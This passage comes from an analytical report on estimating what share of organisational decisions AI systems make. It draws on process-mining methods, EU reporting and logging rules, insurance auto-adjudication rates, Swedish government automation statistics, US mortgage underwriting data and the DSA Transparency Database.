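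Under such a rule, the insurer could report either of its earlier AI shares. The share would be 5% if it held whoever gives final approval primarily responsible, and 18% if it held whoever first proposed the outcome primarily responsible. Fixing the criteria in advance stops a firm from choosing them case by case, but it doesn't make two firms' shares comparable.

The reports have other limits as a measure of AI's share. Like "automated processing" in the GDPR, "algorithm" includes fixed rules, so a count of algorithms in field 57 would not give the AI share. Firms complete that field only when they decide for themselves or manage a client's money at their own discretion, so it stays empty when an outside client makes the decision, even if the client used an algorithm. A supervisor could count trades by actor type, but the reports are confidential, so an outsider would need its permission.

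Regulation 2024/791, which amended the parent law, kept the requirement to identify persons and algorithms. In October 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) consulted on revising the detailed fields. It put the revision on hold in 2025 while it examined how to simplify transaction reporting as a whole.

### What the EU AI Act requires firms to log

The EU AI Act covers many more kinds of decision, but requires less information about each. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the organisation using the system. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation, respectively, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law requires a different period.

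Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force"). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't require logs to show whether a person approved, changed or ignored the output. Article 26 requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary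 competence, training and authority, but not to record what those people did in each case.

The Act would also leave out much of the insurer's work, even if the insurer operated in the EU. Its list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but doesn't expressly include handling private insurance claims, so the model that recommends refusals might not be covered. The 800,000 claims that fixed rules closed would probably not be covered either, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only executes rules written by people. An analyst with every log the Act requires could therefore study how certain AI systems behaved, but would lack records of the other decisions needed to calculate AI's share.

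### A record that would suffice

The insurer could fill these gaps with one short record for each decision. The table below shows what the record for Claim 1002, which belongs to Group B, might contain. The amount and the other details missing from the original log are invented.

| Field | Entry for Claim 1002 |
|---|---|
| Outcome and amount at stake | Refused, $1,500 |
| Proposed by | Learned model: model-02, version 7, at 09:00:12 |
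| Proposed outcome | Refuse |
| Settled by | Person: examiner-214, at 11:42:30 |
| Credentials used | Examiner's own login, no delegation |
| Case file opened | 11:31:05 |
| Options available | Refuse, pay, or request more evidence |
| Source of authority | Register entry 12: examiners may refuse claims up to $5,000 |
| Carried out by | Fixed rule: rules-01, at 11:42:31 |

Three of the fields name an actor and its type, one each for the proposal, the choice that bound the insurer and the execution. This means nobody has to decide which actor was "primarily" responsible before making the record, and different analysts can later apply their own definitions to the same data. If a fixed rule closes a claim alone, the rule would appear under "settled by". If the insurer doesn't know who settled a claim, it should enter "unknown".

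The proposed outcome needs its own field because the final one may differ from it. If examiner 214 had paid the claim against the model's recommendation, the record would show that she changed the outcome. When the two agree, as here, the analyst needs the remaining fields to judge whether she *could* have changed it. They show that she had the case file open for about eleven minutes, had other options on screen and had authority to use them. If the record had no opening time, or listed "refuse" as the only option, her approval would probably be nominal. The record can't prove that she read the file, but it contains the evidence a reviewer would check first.

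The source of authority is the field most likely to be missing from existing logs. For AI agents that act on process data, Yang and colleagues similarly propose attaching a "governance object" to each recommended action, specifying among other things which tool computed each figure and which person or part of the organisation allowed the action. An agent without sufficient authority would have to ask or refuse, and their proposed benchmark would treat both as valid results.

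Much of this information already passes through the insurer's systems. The claims software detects when an examiner opens a file and controls which buttons she sees, and the login service can detect whether an agent is using her credentials. But the insurer has to save these details at the time of the decision. Wang and colleagues point out that if a log omits reasoning or permissions, later processing can only infer them from what the log contains. Even if the insurer started keeping the full record tomorrow, it would still have to use account names and times to estimate who acted on last year's million claims.

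## How does process mining turn a log into a share?

With only last year's log, an analyst can estimate the insurer's shares in seven steps:

1. Extract the events from the insurer's databases.
2. Choose what counts as a case.
3. Discover the process model, a map of the routes that cases took.
4. Find the branching points, where cases took different routes.
5. Mark which activities are decisions.
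6. Classify each resource by actor type.
7. Compute the share of events, decisions or cases that machines handled.

Process-mining software draws the map and finds the branching points. The rest depends largely on the analyst's judgement.

### Extracting and cleaning the data

An analyst can compute a share directly from the tables of a business database, but an event log makes this easier. *ERP Event Logs* (2026), a paper on computing performance measures from such databases, shows that each measure needs its own path through several tables, and that for a rate the analyst must also reconstruct the denominator. The denominator of the insurer's shares is every claim it decided, so a query that finds only the refusals by model-02 isn't enough. With an event log, the analyst can use the same few operations for many measures and only has to name the relevant activities.

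In the insurer's log, each case is a claim. Before counting claims, the analyst has to remove errors, such as wrong dates. ICPM released the coatings company's purchase order log in January 2019 for the BPI Challenge, a yearly competition to analyse a real organisation's data. In *Efficient and Compliant Purchase Order Handling*, Gutermuth, Lahann and colleagues (2019) found events in the log dated as early as January 1948 and as late as April 2020. In another entry, *Balancing Efficiency and Risk in Procure to Pay*, Porter, Masse and colleagues (2019) kept only the cases that began and ended between the start of 2018 and the log's publication, which removed 8,121 of the 1,595,923 events.

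Porter and colleagues also separated finished cases from unfinished ones. Of the 251,463 remaining cases, 196,881 had reached their last step, usually paying an invoice. An unfinished case has no outcome yet, so it doesn't belong in the denominator. If the insurer counted open claims that no examiner had touched as claims without human input, its share would be too high, because many would probably be waiting for one.

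### Finding the branching points

To discover the process, software counts how often each activity directly follows each other one. A common family of methods, the heuristic miners, then calculates how far activity *b* depends on activity *a*:

**dependency = (N(a, b) − N(b, a)) ÷ (N(a, b) + N(b, a) + 1)**

Here N(a, b) is the number of times that *b* directly follows *a*. If payment directly follows receipt in 800,000 claims and never precedes it, the value is almost 1, and the software draws an arrow from receipt to payment. If the insurer runs two checks side by side, and the first directly precedes the second in 510 claims and directly follows it in 490, the value is 20 ÷ 1,001, or 0.02. The checks have no fixed order, so the software draws no arrow between them.

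Gutermuth and colleagues kept only links with a value of at least 0.9. A filter like this is necessary because the purchase orders followed 11,973 different sequences of steps, and a map of them all would be unreadable. But a filter can delete a rare route that ends in a refusal, so an analyst should use the map to find the decisions and then count them in the unfiltered log.

A branching point is an *exclusive* split in the map, where each case takes only one of several routes. At a *parallel* split, a case takes all of them, so nobody has to choose. Gutermuth and colleagues found a parallel split at the start of one type of purchase, where 7,440 cases began with both creating the order item and recording the goods' arrival.

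Branching points and decisions don't match exactly. A claim that a patient withdraws leaves the usual route, but the insurer has decided nothing. The invented bank's choice of interest rate changes a number in the data but creates no branch, because every successful applicant goes on to the same next step. *Discovery of Decision Models Complementary to Process Models* (Bazhenova, 2018) presents separate methods for decisions in the flow of a process and decisions in its data. An analyst can use such methods to list candidate decisions, but still has to ask the organisation which of them bind it.

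### Decision mining

After finding the branching points, the analyst uses decision mining to try to explain why each case took the branch it did. *Human decision point mining in semi-automated workflows* (Houwer, 2020) describes the approach that Rozinat and van der Aalst published in 2006. They treated each branching point as a classification problem, in which an algorithm learns to predict the branch from the data recorded about the case before that point.

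Suppose 1,000 of the insurer's claims reach a branch where the outcome is either payment or refusal. The insurer pays 600 and refuses 400. The analyst makes a table with one row per claim, a column for each fact known beforehand, such as the amount or whether the patient had prior authorisation, and a last column for the branch taken. A decision-tree algorithm then looks for the question that best separates the payments from the refusals. A usual measure of how mixed a group is, called entropy, is

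**H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)**

where *p* is the proportion paid. It is 0 when every claim in the group has the same outcome and 1 when half are paid. Here *p* is 0.6, so H is 0.97. The algorithm might first try asking whether the claim exceeds $1,000. If the insurer paid 60% of claims both above and below that amount, H is still 0.97 in each group, and the question was useless. It then tries prior authorisation. If the insurer paid all 600 claims that had it and refused all 400 that didn't, H falls to 0 in both groups. The learned rule is to pay if there was authorisation and otherwise refuse. With less tidy data, the algorithm would go on to ask further questions within each group.

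Later methods use the case data more widely. Houwer describes one by Mannhardt and colleagues that uses the data while drawing the map, so it can keep a rare route that the data predict well. Another, by Bolt and colleagues, learns decision trees for two variants of a process and compares their rules.

A perfect rule shows that the insurer could automate the branch, at least for claims like those in the log, but the insurer may not have done so. Examiners could have read all 1,000 files and applied the insurer's written policy on authorisation every time. They would have produced the same table as a fixed rule, and the algorithm would have learned the same tree.

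Decision mining may find no good rule for a branch even when software chose it. A learned model might base its refusals on the text of medical files, which the log doesn't contain, or software might pick claims at random for an audit. In both cases, the table would contain little that predicts the branch. Decision mining therefore helps the analyst locate decisions and see which facts mattered, but the actor type has to come from another source.

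### An attempt to detect human decisions

In a master's thesis at the Open University of the Netherlands, Houwer tried to infer the actor type from behaviour. The idea came from online games, where Choi and colleagues had detected bots (programs that pose as players) by features such as repeating certain actions much more often than people do. Houwer reasoned that behaviour might also reveal which decision points in an office process were human decisions.

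The data were IT support tickets from May to November 2019. Of 19,039 tickets, 11,746 had a complete history from opening to closing, with 45,131 events. Houwer planned to discover the process, mine its decision points, build a model of typically human behaviour, and compare that model with the mined decisions to identify which decisions were human.

Only the first part worked. The software drew a plausible map of the tickets' routes, but the decision miner couldn't build a tree because the log had only eight attributes. Most were ticket statuses and times, and none recorded who had acted. Choi and colleagues had about 50 attributes, as well as earlier research on styles of play. Houwer found no comparable research on office work, so he wrote the behaviour model by hand. The final comparison gave no results, partly because one tool's output didn't work as input for the next.

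The thesis therefore provides no evidence that the method can detect human decisions, but the failure doesn't show that the method would also fail on a richer log. A proper test would need a log with steps already labelled as human or automated, so that the researcher could check the predictions. ICPM's *BPI Challenge* describes a candidate, a university's log of travel expenses from the 2020 competition. The log lists the resource for each step as the system, a staff member or unknown, though the entry is sometimes missing.

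### Three rates

Without a working method of that kind, analysts have to classify resources by their account names and any timing patterns. They should do this event by event, because the name of an activity doesn't reveal who did it. For one supplier to the coatings company, Porter and colleagues found 3,802 records of goods arriving. Automatic accounts made 13.7% of these records and human users made the rest, with no discernible difference between the two sets of cases.

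Timestamps can suggest that software is acting through a human account. In the German farm-payments log, which has about 2.5 million events, some actions are explicitly labelled as automatic. According to the IEEE CIS Task Force on Process Mining, other automatic actions are apparent only because one user performed a large number of them at about the same time. Porter and colleagues found human accounts that created purchase requests at midnight or 1 a.m. on work nights. An analyst could move such events from "person" to "unknown" until someone at the organisation explains them.

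The analyst can then compute three rates:

- The **event rate** is the number of events by machines divided by the number of all events.
- The **decision rate** is the number of decisions that machines settled divided by the number of all decisions.
- The **case rate** is the number of cases with no human event divided by the number of all cases.

To see how they differ, suppose that each of the insurer's 850,000 Group A claims has two events, each of the 130,000 Group B claims has three, and each of the 20,000 Group C claims has ten, eight of them by an examiner. Suppose also that 100,000 of the Group A claims arrive on paper and a clerk types them in, so the clerk's account appears beside "Receive claim".

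| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate | 1,900,000 of 2,290,000 events | 83% |
| Decision rate | 850,000 of 1,000,000 decisions | 85% |
| Case rate | 750,000 of 1,000,000 cases | 75% |

The clerks lower the case rate by ten points, although typing in a claim doesn't count as human input. The decision rate leaves them out, and it is the only one of the three rates that the analyst can split by actor type to get an AI share, such as the 5% that the insurer's log supports.

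### Automation rates in commercial tools

Commercial process-mining tools often include a ready-made figure. UiPath's *Efficiency*, a documentation page for the 2022 version of the company's process-mining software, defines the "automation rate" as the percentage of events that are automated, which is an event rate in the terms above. The software counts the events whose "Automated" field is true, so whoever prepares the data must first decide which events to mark as automated.

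A short invented trace shows how little such a rate can reveal about decisions:

| Event | Actor | Decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Receive claim | Software | No |
| Fetch medical file | Software | No |
| Refuse claim | Examiner | Yes |
| Send letter | Software | No |
| Archive file | Software | No |

Four of the five events are automated, so the automation rate is 80%. The examiner makes the only decision, so the decision rate is zero. If every claim followed this trace, the insurer could report 80% automation while people made all its decisions. It could reach 90% by logging five more software steps, such as a backup or an update to the patient's account. The automation rate can also understate the decision rate. If clerks opened the post, typed in the claim, printed the letter and posted it, but software chose the refusal, the automation rate would be 20% and the decision rate 100%.

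Real processes also have many steps for each outcome. *A Systematic Literature Review on Process-Aware Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that the 2012 BPI Challenge log, which covers loan and overdraft applications at a Dutch financial institution, has 262,200 events for 13,087 applications, or about 20 each. If each application ends in one decision to grant or refuse, that decision makes up about 5% of the events, so an event rate mostly measures the other steps.

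The automation rate still suits its purpose, which is to help find steps to automate. UiPath shows it on a dashboard next to the cost of manual events and the time people spend on them. A manager who wants to reduce typing needs to know how many steps people still perform. But it would be a mistake to quote the rate as the share of decisions that machines make.

### One event, several objects

Counts of decisions can also go wrong when one act affects several items. Suppose a hospital sends the insurer one bill covering twelve claims of $1,000 each, and an examiner approves the whole bill at once. Software settles another 88 claims of $1,000 each by itself.

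In an ordinary event log, each event belongs to one case. If each claim is a case, the examiner's single approval of a bill covering twelve claims has to appear in the history of all twelve, so the analyst copies it twelve times. If each copy also carries the bill's full $12,000, the examiner's total becomes 12 × $12,000 = $144,000, compared with $88,000 for software. People then appear to have decided 62% of the money, when they actually decided $12,000 of $100,000, or 12%.

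An object-centric log stores the approval once and links it to the bill and the twelve claims, so the analyst can count the amount once and see that twelve outcomes came from one act. The analyst still has to choose whether to count acts or outcomes. Software made 88 of 89 decisions (99%) if the unit is the act, and 88 of 100 (88%) if it is the outcome of a claim. The second figure is the right one under the earlier rule of one decision for each final outcome, but the first helps show how much attention each outcome got.

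Purchase orders can raise the same problem on a larger scale. Porter and colleagues found that one purchase document could have up to 429 items, which tended to appear in the log at about the same time. Since each item is a case with its own creation event, an employee who placed one such order could appear to have acted 429 times. Khayatbashi, Hartig and Jalali (2023) published an object-centric version of the log, *BPI Challenge 2019 (OCEL)*, but a conversion can't restore approvals that the original left out.

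Some object-centric logs that contain approvals are simulated. One of the four new example logs in *OCEL 2.0 Resources* (2024) simulates a purchasing process, based on knowledge of a real business system. *Procure-To-Payment (P2P) Object-centric Event Log in OCEL 2.0 Standard* (2023) describes this log, in which each purchase request must be approved before the purchase can proceed. An analyst could use it to practise calculating a decision rate, but the result would reflect the simulation's design rather than how any firm works.

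### Bounds from a real log

The coatings company's log, with its users already labelled as human or automatic, shows how far the procedure gets with real data. Porter and colleagues give these figures for the events that remained after their date filter:

- About 25% of events have no user.
- The busiest of the 20 automatic accounts, batch_06, performed 2.4%.
- Human users performed at least 49%, which is their total for six common activities that automatic accounts also performed.

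They don't give a total for all the automatic accounts, but it must lie between 2.4% and 26%, since 49% and 25% leave only 26%. The machine share of events then depends on how the analyst treats those without a user:

| Events without a user | Lowest machine share | Highest machine share |
|---|---|---|
| Count as human | 2.4% | 26% |
| Leave out | 3% | 35% |
| Count as machine | 27% | 51% |

So these published figures are compatible with any machine share from 2.4% to 51%. Anyone who downloads the log can count the automatic accounts' events exactly, which would remove the difference between the two columns but leave the 25-point difference between the first and last rows. Some of the events without a user may not be the company's own acts. For example, suppliers perform "Vendor creates invoice", one of the most common activities in the log. The analyst should leave such events out of both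 the numerator and the denominator.

These are only event rates. To get a decision rate, the analyst has to mark which events are decisions, and the most important decisions, the approvals of orders and invoices, are missing from the log. The log does include payments and the removal of payment blocks. The company blocks payment of many invoices until the goods arrive, and according to ICPM, either a user or an automatic process can remove the block.

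The log records a user more often for payments than for events overall. Porter and colleagues found no user for 4% of payments, or 7% by value, although the figure reached 14% in some spending categories, such as packaging. For payments alone, events without a user therefore widen the bounds by only four points, or seven if the analyst weights payments by value. Counting only decisions may give a narrower range than counting every event.

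The human labels on payments are doubtful. The busiest human account, user_002, performed 10% of all the events, which is about 159,000 in just under thirteen months, or more than 500 for every working day. It was one of the two accounts that specialised most heavily in payments, and the company made most payments on fixed days, usually the first and last Thursday of the month. Porter and colleagues treat "user" as meaning manual, which they call a key assumption. More likely, a person using user_002 started a payment run and software then paid each invoice that was due. If so, the log records one human act as thousands, and nobody examined most of those invoices at the time of payment. Reclassifying that one account as a machine would raise the lowest possible machine share from 2.4% to about 12%. This explanation can't be confirmed from the log, but the company could check it by asking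 whoever used the account.

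## What do straight-through processing and auto-adjudication rates already show?

Banks, insurers and government agencies have calculated versions of the case rate for decades, usually to keep track of costs. Banks call it the *straight-through processing rate*, the share of cases completed with no manual step, and US health insurers call it the *auto-adjudication rate*. The idea started in payments and securities settlement, where a clerk who has to correct an account number delays the transfer and makes it more expensive. Each field divides different things:

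| Field | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Payments that go through with nobody correcting or re-entering them | All payment instructions processed |
| Securities settlement | Trades that software matches and settles with no manual step | All trades processed |
| US health claims | Claims that software approves or refuses | All claims processed |
| Swedish parental benefit | Decisions made with no caseworker looking at the case | All parental-benefit decisions |
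| Swedish income tax | Returns that software handles from start to finish | All returns from individuals and sole traders |
| US mortgages | Applications that an automated system evaluates | All applications that receive a credit decision |

The rates for payments and settlement are a poor measure of how often software makes decisions. The customer has already chosen to pay, or the trader to buy, and the software carries out the instruction. It makes a decision only in exceptional cases, such as when it blocks a payment as suspicious. With claims, taxes and benefits, software can decide the outcome itself. The mortgage row differs from the others because a lender can still overrule the system.

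### Health claims in the United States

*Claims Auto-Adjudication Rate*, from the benchmark seller OpsDog, defines the rate as the percentage of claims that a rule-based system approves or denies automatically. AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, put it at 37% in 2002, 75% in 2009 and 79% in 2011, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. The 2011 figure is now fifteen years old. The share of claims that arrived electronically also rose, from 82% in 2009 to 94% in 2011. This probably explains part of the increase in auto-adjudication over those two years, since software can't check a paper claim until someone has typed or scanned it.

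Official sources describe the automation in more detail but don't give a rate. *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026) is a chapter by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. It covers the private contractors that process claims for traditional Medicare. In the 2023 fiscal year they handled more than 1.1 billion claims and paid out about $431.5 billion. Their software first checks that a claim is complete, then looks for duplicates and applies coverage and payment rules. These rules include more than 4.5 million coding checks, which catch items that a provider shouldn't bill together or in such large quantities, such as the trimming of 13 toenails.

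Medicare's software rejects exact duplicate claims or may deny them automatically. Suspected duplicates go to more complex checks, a member of staff or both. Medicare therefore automates some denials using written rules.

A few insurers publish their own rates. Delta Dental of Illinois' *Performance Results* (2025) gives an auto-adjudication rate of 86%, next to a count of 2,645,668 paid claims. The insurer calculated the rate itself, and dental claims are probably simpler than hospital claims. If the denominator is paid claims, the rate leaves out every refusal, and the share of all claims decided without a person could be higher or lower than 86%.

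### Taxes and benefits in Sweden

The most complete public count comes from Sweden's national audit office. For Riksrevisionen's *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), a report on automated decision-making in central government, auditors surveyed state agencies and examined three of them closely. The 13 agencies that answered made about 148 million decisions about individuals and companies in 2019:

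| How the agencies decided | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatically | 121 million | 82% |
| In an automated process, but with staff involved | 16 million | 11% |
| Outside any automated process | 11 million | 7% |

None of the decisions used AI.

The total of 148 million is an estimate, because the agencies don't normally add up their decisions. If they undercounted manual decisions, the automated share is too high. If they missed 20 million, for instance, the share would be 121 million of 168 million, or 72%. The total also leaves out decisions that aren't directed at the public or companies, such as hiring and procurement.

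A few very large processes dominate the 82%. Three agencies, responsible for social insurance, tax and transport, made 80% of the automated decisions. Riksrevisionen looked at one process in each:

| Process | Decisions in 2019 | Fully automated | Automated since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental benefit | 3.3 million | 56% | 2014 |
| Personal income tax | 6.7 million | 89.7% of returns | Probably the 1980s |
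| Driving-licence permits | 353,000 | 56% | 2010 |

The transport agency automated its first four decision processes in the 1970s. By 2019 the 13 agencies had 112 automated processes, and the earliest generally covered more decisions each than later ones. Much of the 82% may therefore come from decades-old software. The figures are from 2019, so they don't show how far Swedish agencies have since replaced rules with learned models.

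### Mortgages, where the recommendation survives

US mortgage data are unusual because they record both a machine's recommendation and the final decision. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most lenders to report their loan applications to the government. Since 2018, lenders that used an automated underwriting system have also had to report which system they used and its result, although small lenders are exempt.

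The three main systems are Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor and the TOTAL scorecard of the Federal Housing Administration, which insures home loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders. Each system uses statistical models of past defaults to estimate a loan's risk and also checks the rules of the loan programme, so in the terms used for the invented insurer, it is partly a learned model and partly a set of fixed rules.

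Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used the confidential version of these data to test whether lenders discriminate. They began with nearly 15 million applications from 2018 and 2019 to buy or refinance a home. They kept applications that had a valid credit score and were for typical 30-year fixed-rate loans small enough for the government-backed programmes. Nearly 90% of those had gone through one of the three systems, which left a sample of 8,975,213 applications.

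They counted a system as recommending denial whenever it did not find a loan both safe enough and eligible. By this definition the systems turned down 6% of applicants. Lenders denied 10%, and the lender and the system disagreed on 9% of applications. Lenders denied about 7% of the applicants whom the systems would have accepted, and about 60% of those whom the systems would have turned down. For every 1,000 applications, these rates imply roughly the following:

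| System's recommendation | Lender approved | Lender denied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 874 | 66 | 940 |
| Deny | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 898 | 102 | 1,000 |

Lenders and the systems agreed on 910 of the 1,000 applications (91%), mostly because both approved nearly everyone. If lenders had ignored the systems and denied 10% of applicants at random, they would still have agreed with the systems about 85% of the time (0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.10). But lenders went against the systems in about two-thirds of their denials, since 66 of the 102 applicants they denied had a favourable recommendation.

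Bhutta and colleagues describe several reasons why lenders depart from a recommendation. The lender may have stricter standards of its own, known in the industry as overlays, for example because it fears having to take back a loan that later defaults. An employee may be unable to verify the applicant's income, or the house may be worth less than expected. An underwriter, the employee who makes the final decision, may also approve an applicant despite an unfavourable recommendation if the applicant has a good explanation for a blemish on their credit history.

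These reasons affect what the 9% can show about human input. A low appraisal changes the facts, and the system might also have recommended denial if it had included the appraisal. An overlay could be a fixed rule that every underwriter at the lender has to apply. Overlays seem important because lenders differed greatly in strictness. After accounting for the system's recommendation and the recorded risk factors, the strictest third of lenders were 13 percentage points more likely to deny a White applicant than the least strict third. (This measure uses only White applicants so that discrimination against minorities doesn't affect it.) Applicants to the stricter lenders did not appear riskier. Many departures therefore probably came from company policy rather than an underwriter's view of one applicant.

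The outcome differed from the recommendation in 9% of cases, so the systems made at most 91% of the decisions. Their true share could be far lower because these data, like the insurer's log, don't show whether people actually agreed with a recommendation or just signed off on it.

It is easy to confuse a recommendation with a decision when summarising the data. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) uses the public version for six large states and counts 24.4 million credit decisions from 2019 to 2023. Its table labels 16.6 million of them, or 68%, "AUS-decided applications", but lenders decided these applications after automated underwriting systems (AUS) evaluated them. In the same table, Desktop Underwriter produced 56% of the systems' recommendations in 2023, so one change to it could affect more than half of the applications that such systems evaluate.

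*Managers versus Machines* (2022) supports this caution with evidence from another kind of lending. It examines credit ratings at a bank where a scorecard proposed a preliminary rating and a manager assigned the final one. It reports that the final ratings differed substantially from the scorecard's, but that fairly simple machine-learning algorithms could reproduce the managers' choices with more than 95% accuracy. The bank could probably have automated most of these decisions, but at the time people were making them and often overruling the software.

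### From an automation rate to an AI share

In the Swedish count, 82% of decisions were automated and none involved AI, so an automation rate can be much higher than an AI share. It would be the same error to treat the automation rate as an AI share for Medicare's coding checks, or for the health claims that US insurers handled in 2011, 79% of which were adjudicated automatically. An organisation can correct this error if it knows which program closed each case and whether that program was a rule or a learned model, but outsiders can't correct it from the published rate alone.

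In some businesses, the share of decisions made automatically is nearly the same as the share made by AI. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) describes online lenders that use machine-learning models for underwriting, which reduces or even eliminates human discretion. If such a lender reported that it decided 90% of applications automatically, AI would probably have made most of those decisions. If a Swedish tax office had reported the same rate in 2019, AI would have made none of them.

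Surveys of AI use don't show what share of decisions AI makes, because they count companies. In May 2025 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, announced that 84% of the health insurers it had surveyed in 16 states used AI or machine learning in some capacity (NAIC, 2025). NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) reports use in production at 62% for claims adjudication and 29% for prior authorisation, in which an insurer approves a treatment before the patient receives it. An insurer that used a model on one claim in a thousand would count the same as one that used it on every claim, so multiplying 62% by an auto-adjudication rate would not give the share of claims decided by AI.

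An automation rate can also underestimate AI's share, because AI may work on the cases that staff handle. The rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on that share. In June 2026 the insurer Aetna announced the second version of an "AI-powered agentic claims advisor platform", which CVS Health's *Aetna Reduces Claims Processing Time by More Than 20% With AI* (2026) says is meant to streamline claims processing. If an examiner takes such a tool's advice and closes the claim, the claim counts as manual. A refusal that a doctor signed without opening the file, as journalists reported at the insurer Cigna, would also count as manual.

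AI can also act before the case begins. MedPAC describes a Medicare trial that started in 2026 and uses AI in the prior authorisation of selected services. When the claim later arrives, Medicare's software checks it for an authorisation number if the service requires one. The claims log might show that the bill was paid under a fixed rule, although the important choice came weeks earlier in another system. An analyst would have to link the claim to the earlier authorisation case to correct for this.

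### Refusals

Organisations often automate approvals more readily than refusals. Sweden's parental-benefit system, for example, never refuses an application, even in part, and sends any case it can't approve to a caseworker. The benefit's 56% automation rate therefore combines a higher rate for approvals with zero for refusals. If caseworkers hypothetically refused 10% of applications, software would have made 56 of every 90 approvals, or 62%.

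US insurers describe a similar policy for prior authorisation. AHIP says its members use AI to speed up approvals but don't refuse requests on the basis of an algorithm alone, and that a licensed clinician reviews refusals involving clinical factors, as Becker's reported in *How payers are 'embracing AI's benefits'*. This is the industry's own account, and it covers requests for treatment, not the bills that follow. Some organisations do automate adverse decisions. Medicare automatically refuses duplicates, and the practice isn't limited to harmless clerical cases, since Michigan's unemployment agency let software accuse claimants of fraud.

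An automation rate for all decisions can make the machine's role in refusals look larger or smaller than it is. The solution is simple if the organisation has the data, because it can publish one rate for approvals and another for refusals. An outsider can sometimes set a lower limit. Suppose that an insurer decides 85% of its claims automatically and refuses 19%. It pays the other 81%, so even if software made every one of those payments, another 4% of claims must be automatic refusals. At least 4 of every 19 refusals, or 21%, then had no manual step. In general,

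**lowest automated share of refusals = (automation rate + refusal rate − 100%) ÷ refusal rate**

or zero if the result is negative.

The 19% is realistic. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* found that large companies selling insurance through the federal marketplace refused an average of 19% of in-network claims, with rates ranging from 8% to 25%. An insurer that automated 79% of its claims and refused 19% would have a lower limit of zero, so the method only works when at least one of the two rates is high. Both rates must also cover the same claims in the same year.

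### Cases that people touch before or after the decision

A case can count as automated even though a person worked on it. When Swedish software can't handle a case, a caseworker may decide it, or may fix the problem and return the case to the system, which then makes what Riksrevisionen calls an automated decision. A rate based on who took the last step would count a returned case as untouched. This overstates the share of decisions made without human input if the caseworker's correction could have changed the outcome, as correcting an income could, but not if the caseworker only fixed a misspelled name. An analyst can find returned cases by searching the log for any human event before the decision, but must know what the person changed to classify them.

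Human work can also come after the decision. Medicare's contractors review some claims after paying them, and other firms audit payments and try to recover mistaken ones. Such a review is a separate decision, like the supervisor's reversal of a refusal, but an insurer that describes its final outcomes should not count the reopened claim as untouched. If people later reconsider 5 of 100 automatic decisions, software made all 100 original decisions but produced only 95 of the final outcomes without human involvement. Linking appeals and audits to the original cases corrects the figure, provided enough time has passed, since a count taken in December would miss most appeals against November's refusals.

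### The hard cases

In Sweden the software generally handles cases that clear conditions can settle, and caseworkers take those that need judgement, investigation or more information, so staff don't receive a random sample of cases. Processing times reflect this. Parental-benefit decisions took 8.3 days on average in 2019. The 56% that were fully automated averaged 3.1 days, so the other 44% must have averaged about 15. Some of that was waiting time, so it doesn't measure how hard the caseworkers worked.

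If every case counts equally, an organisation can have a high automation rate while people still make most of the difficult decisions. The rate can still be correct as a count, but it is a poor guide to how much judgement the organisation has handed to software. Weighting cases by value can correct part of this, as it did for the insurer, but a low-value claim can still be difficult. Publishing separate rates for each kind of case would help more.

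The selection also makes changes over time hard to interpret. Suppose an agency automates 80 of its 100 cases one year, then receives 100 extra simple applications the next, all of which its software can approve. Its rate rises from 80% to 90%, although the software has taken over none of the staff's work. The agency would have to compare the same kinds of case in both years to find out whether any decisions had moved from people to software.

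## What does the largest public log of decisions show?

Online platforms in the EU have to file a public record each time they restrict a post, advert or product listing, and state how far software made the decision. The records go into the Transparency Database, which opened in September 2023 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. On 2 September 2026 the European Commission, which runs the database, counted 3,804,771,378 records from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. That is about 21 million a day, so platforms file as many decisions in a week as the 13 Swedish agencies made in a year. The platforms marked 43% of the decisions in those 180 days as fully automated.

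### What platforms declare

Under Article 17 of the DSA, a platform that removes or restricts someone's content must send that person a *statement of reasons*, which gives the type of restriction, its grounds and the facts behind it. The database collects copies of these statements. Platforms remove personal data before filing them, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database doesn't contain the restricted content. Outsiders therefore can't use it to re-judge cases.

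Platforms must fill in two fields about automation. The European Commission's *API and Schema* defines them as follows:

| Field | Allowed values | Description |
|---|---|---|
| automated_detection | "Yes" or "No" | Whether the platform took the decision "in respect of automatically detected means" |
| automated_decision | "Fully automated", "Partially automated" or "Not Automated" | None beyond the list of values |

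The European Commission's *Research API* describes the detection field more plainly, as "Whether detection was automated", but describes the decision field only as "Automated decision indicator". Neither page gives a test to tell a partially automated decision from a fully automated one. The Commission revised the database's categories of violation in July 2025, but its list of changes includes neither automation field.

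In some ways this is better than the logs discussed so far. Platforms can't leave the fields blank, whereas a quarter of the events in the coatings company's log had no user. The two fields also distinguish a post that software found and a moderator removed from one that software both found and removed. However, there is no "unknown" value, so a platform that doesn't know how it reached a decision still has to choose a label.

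One sample record in *Research API* shows that Amazon disabled access to a product listing on Amazon Store because it didn't comply with Germany's law on electrical equipment. Amazon marked the decision as partially automated. That label would apply whether an employee studied the listing or approved it in a batch of several hundred.

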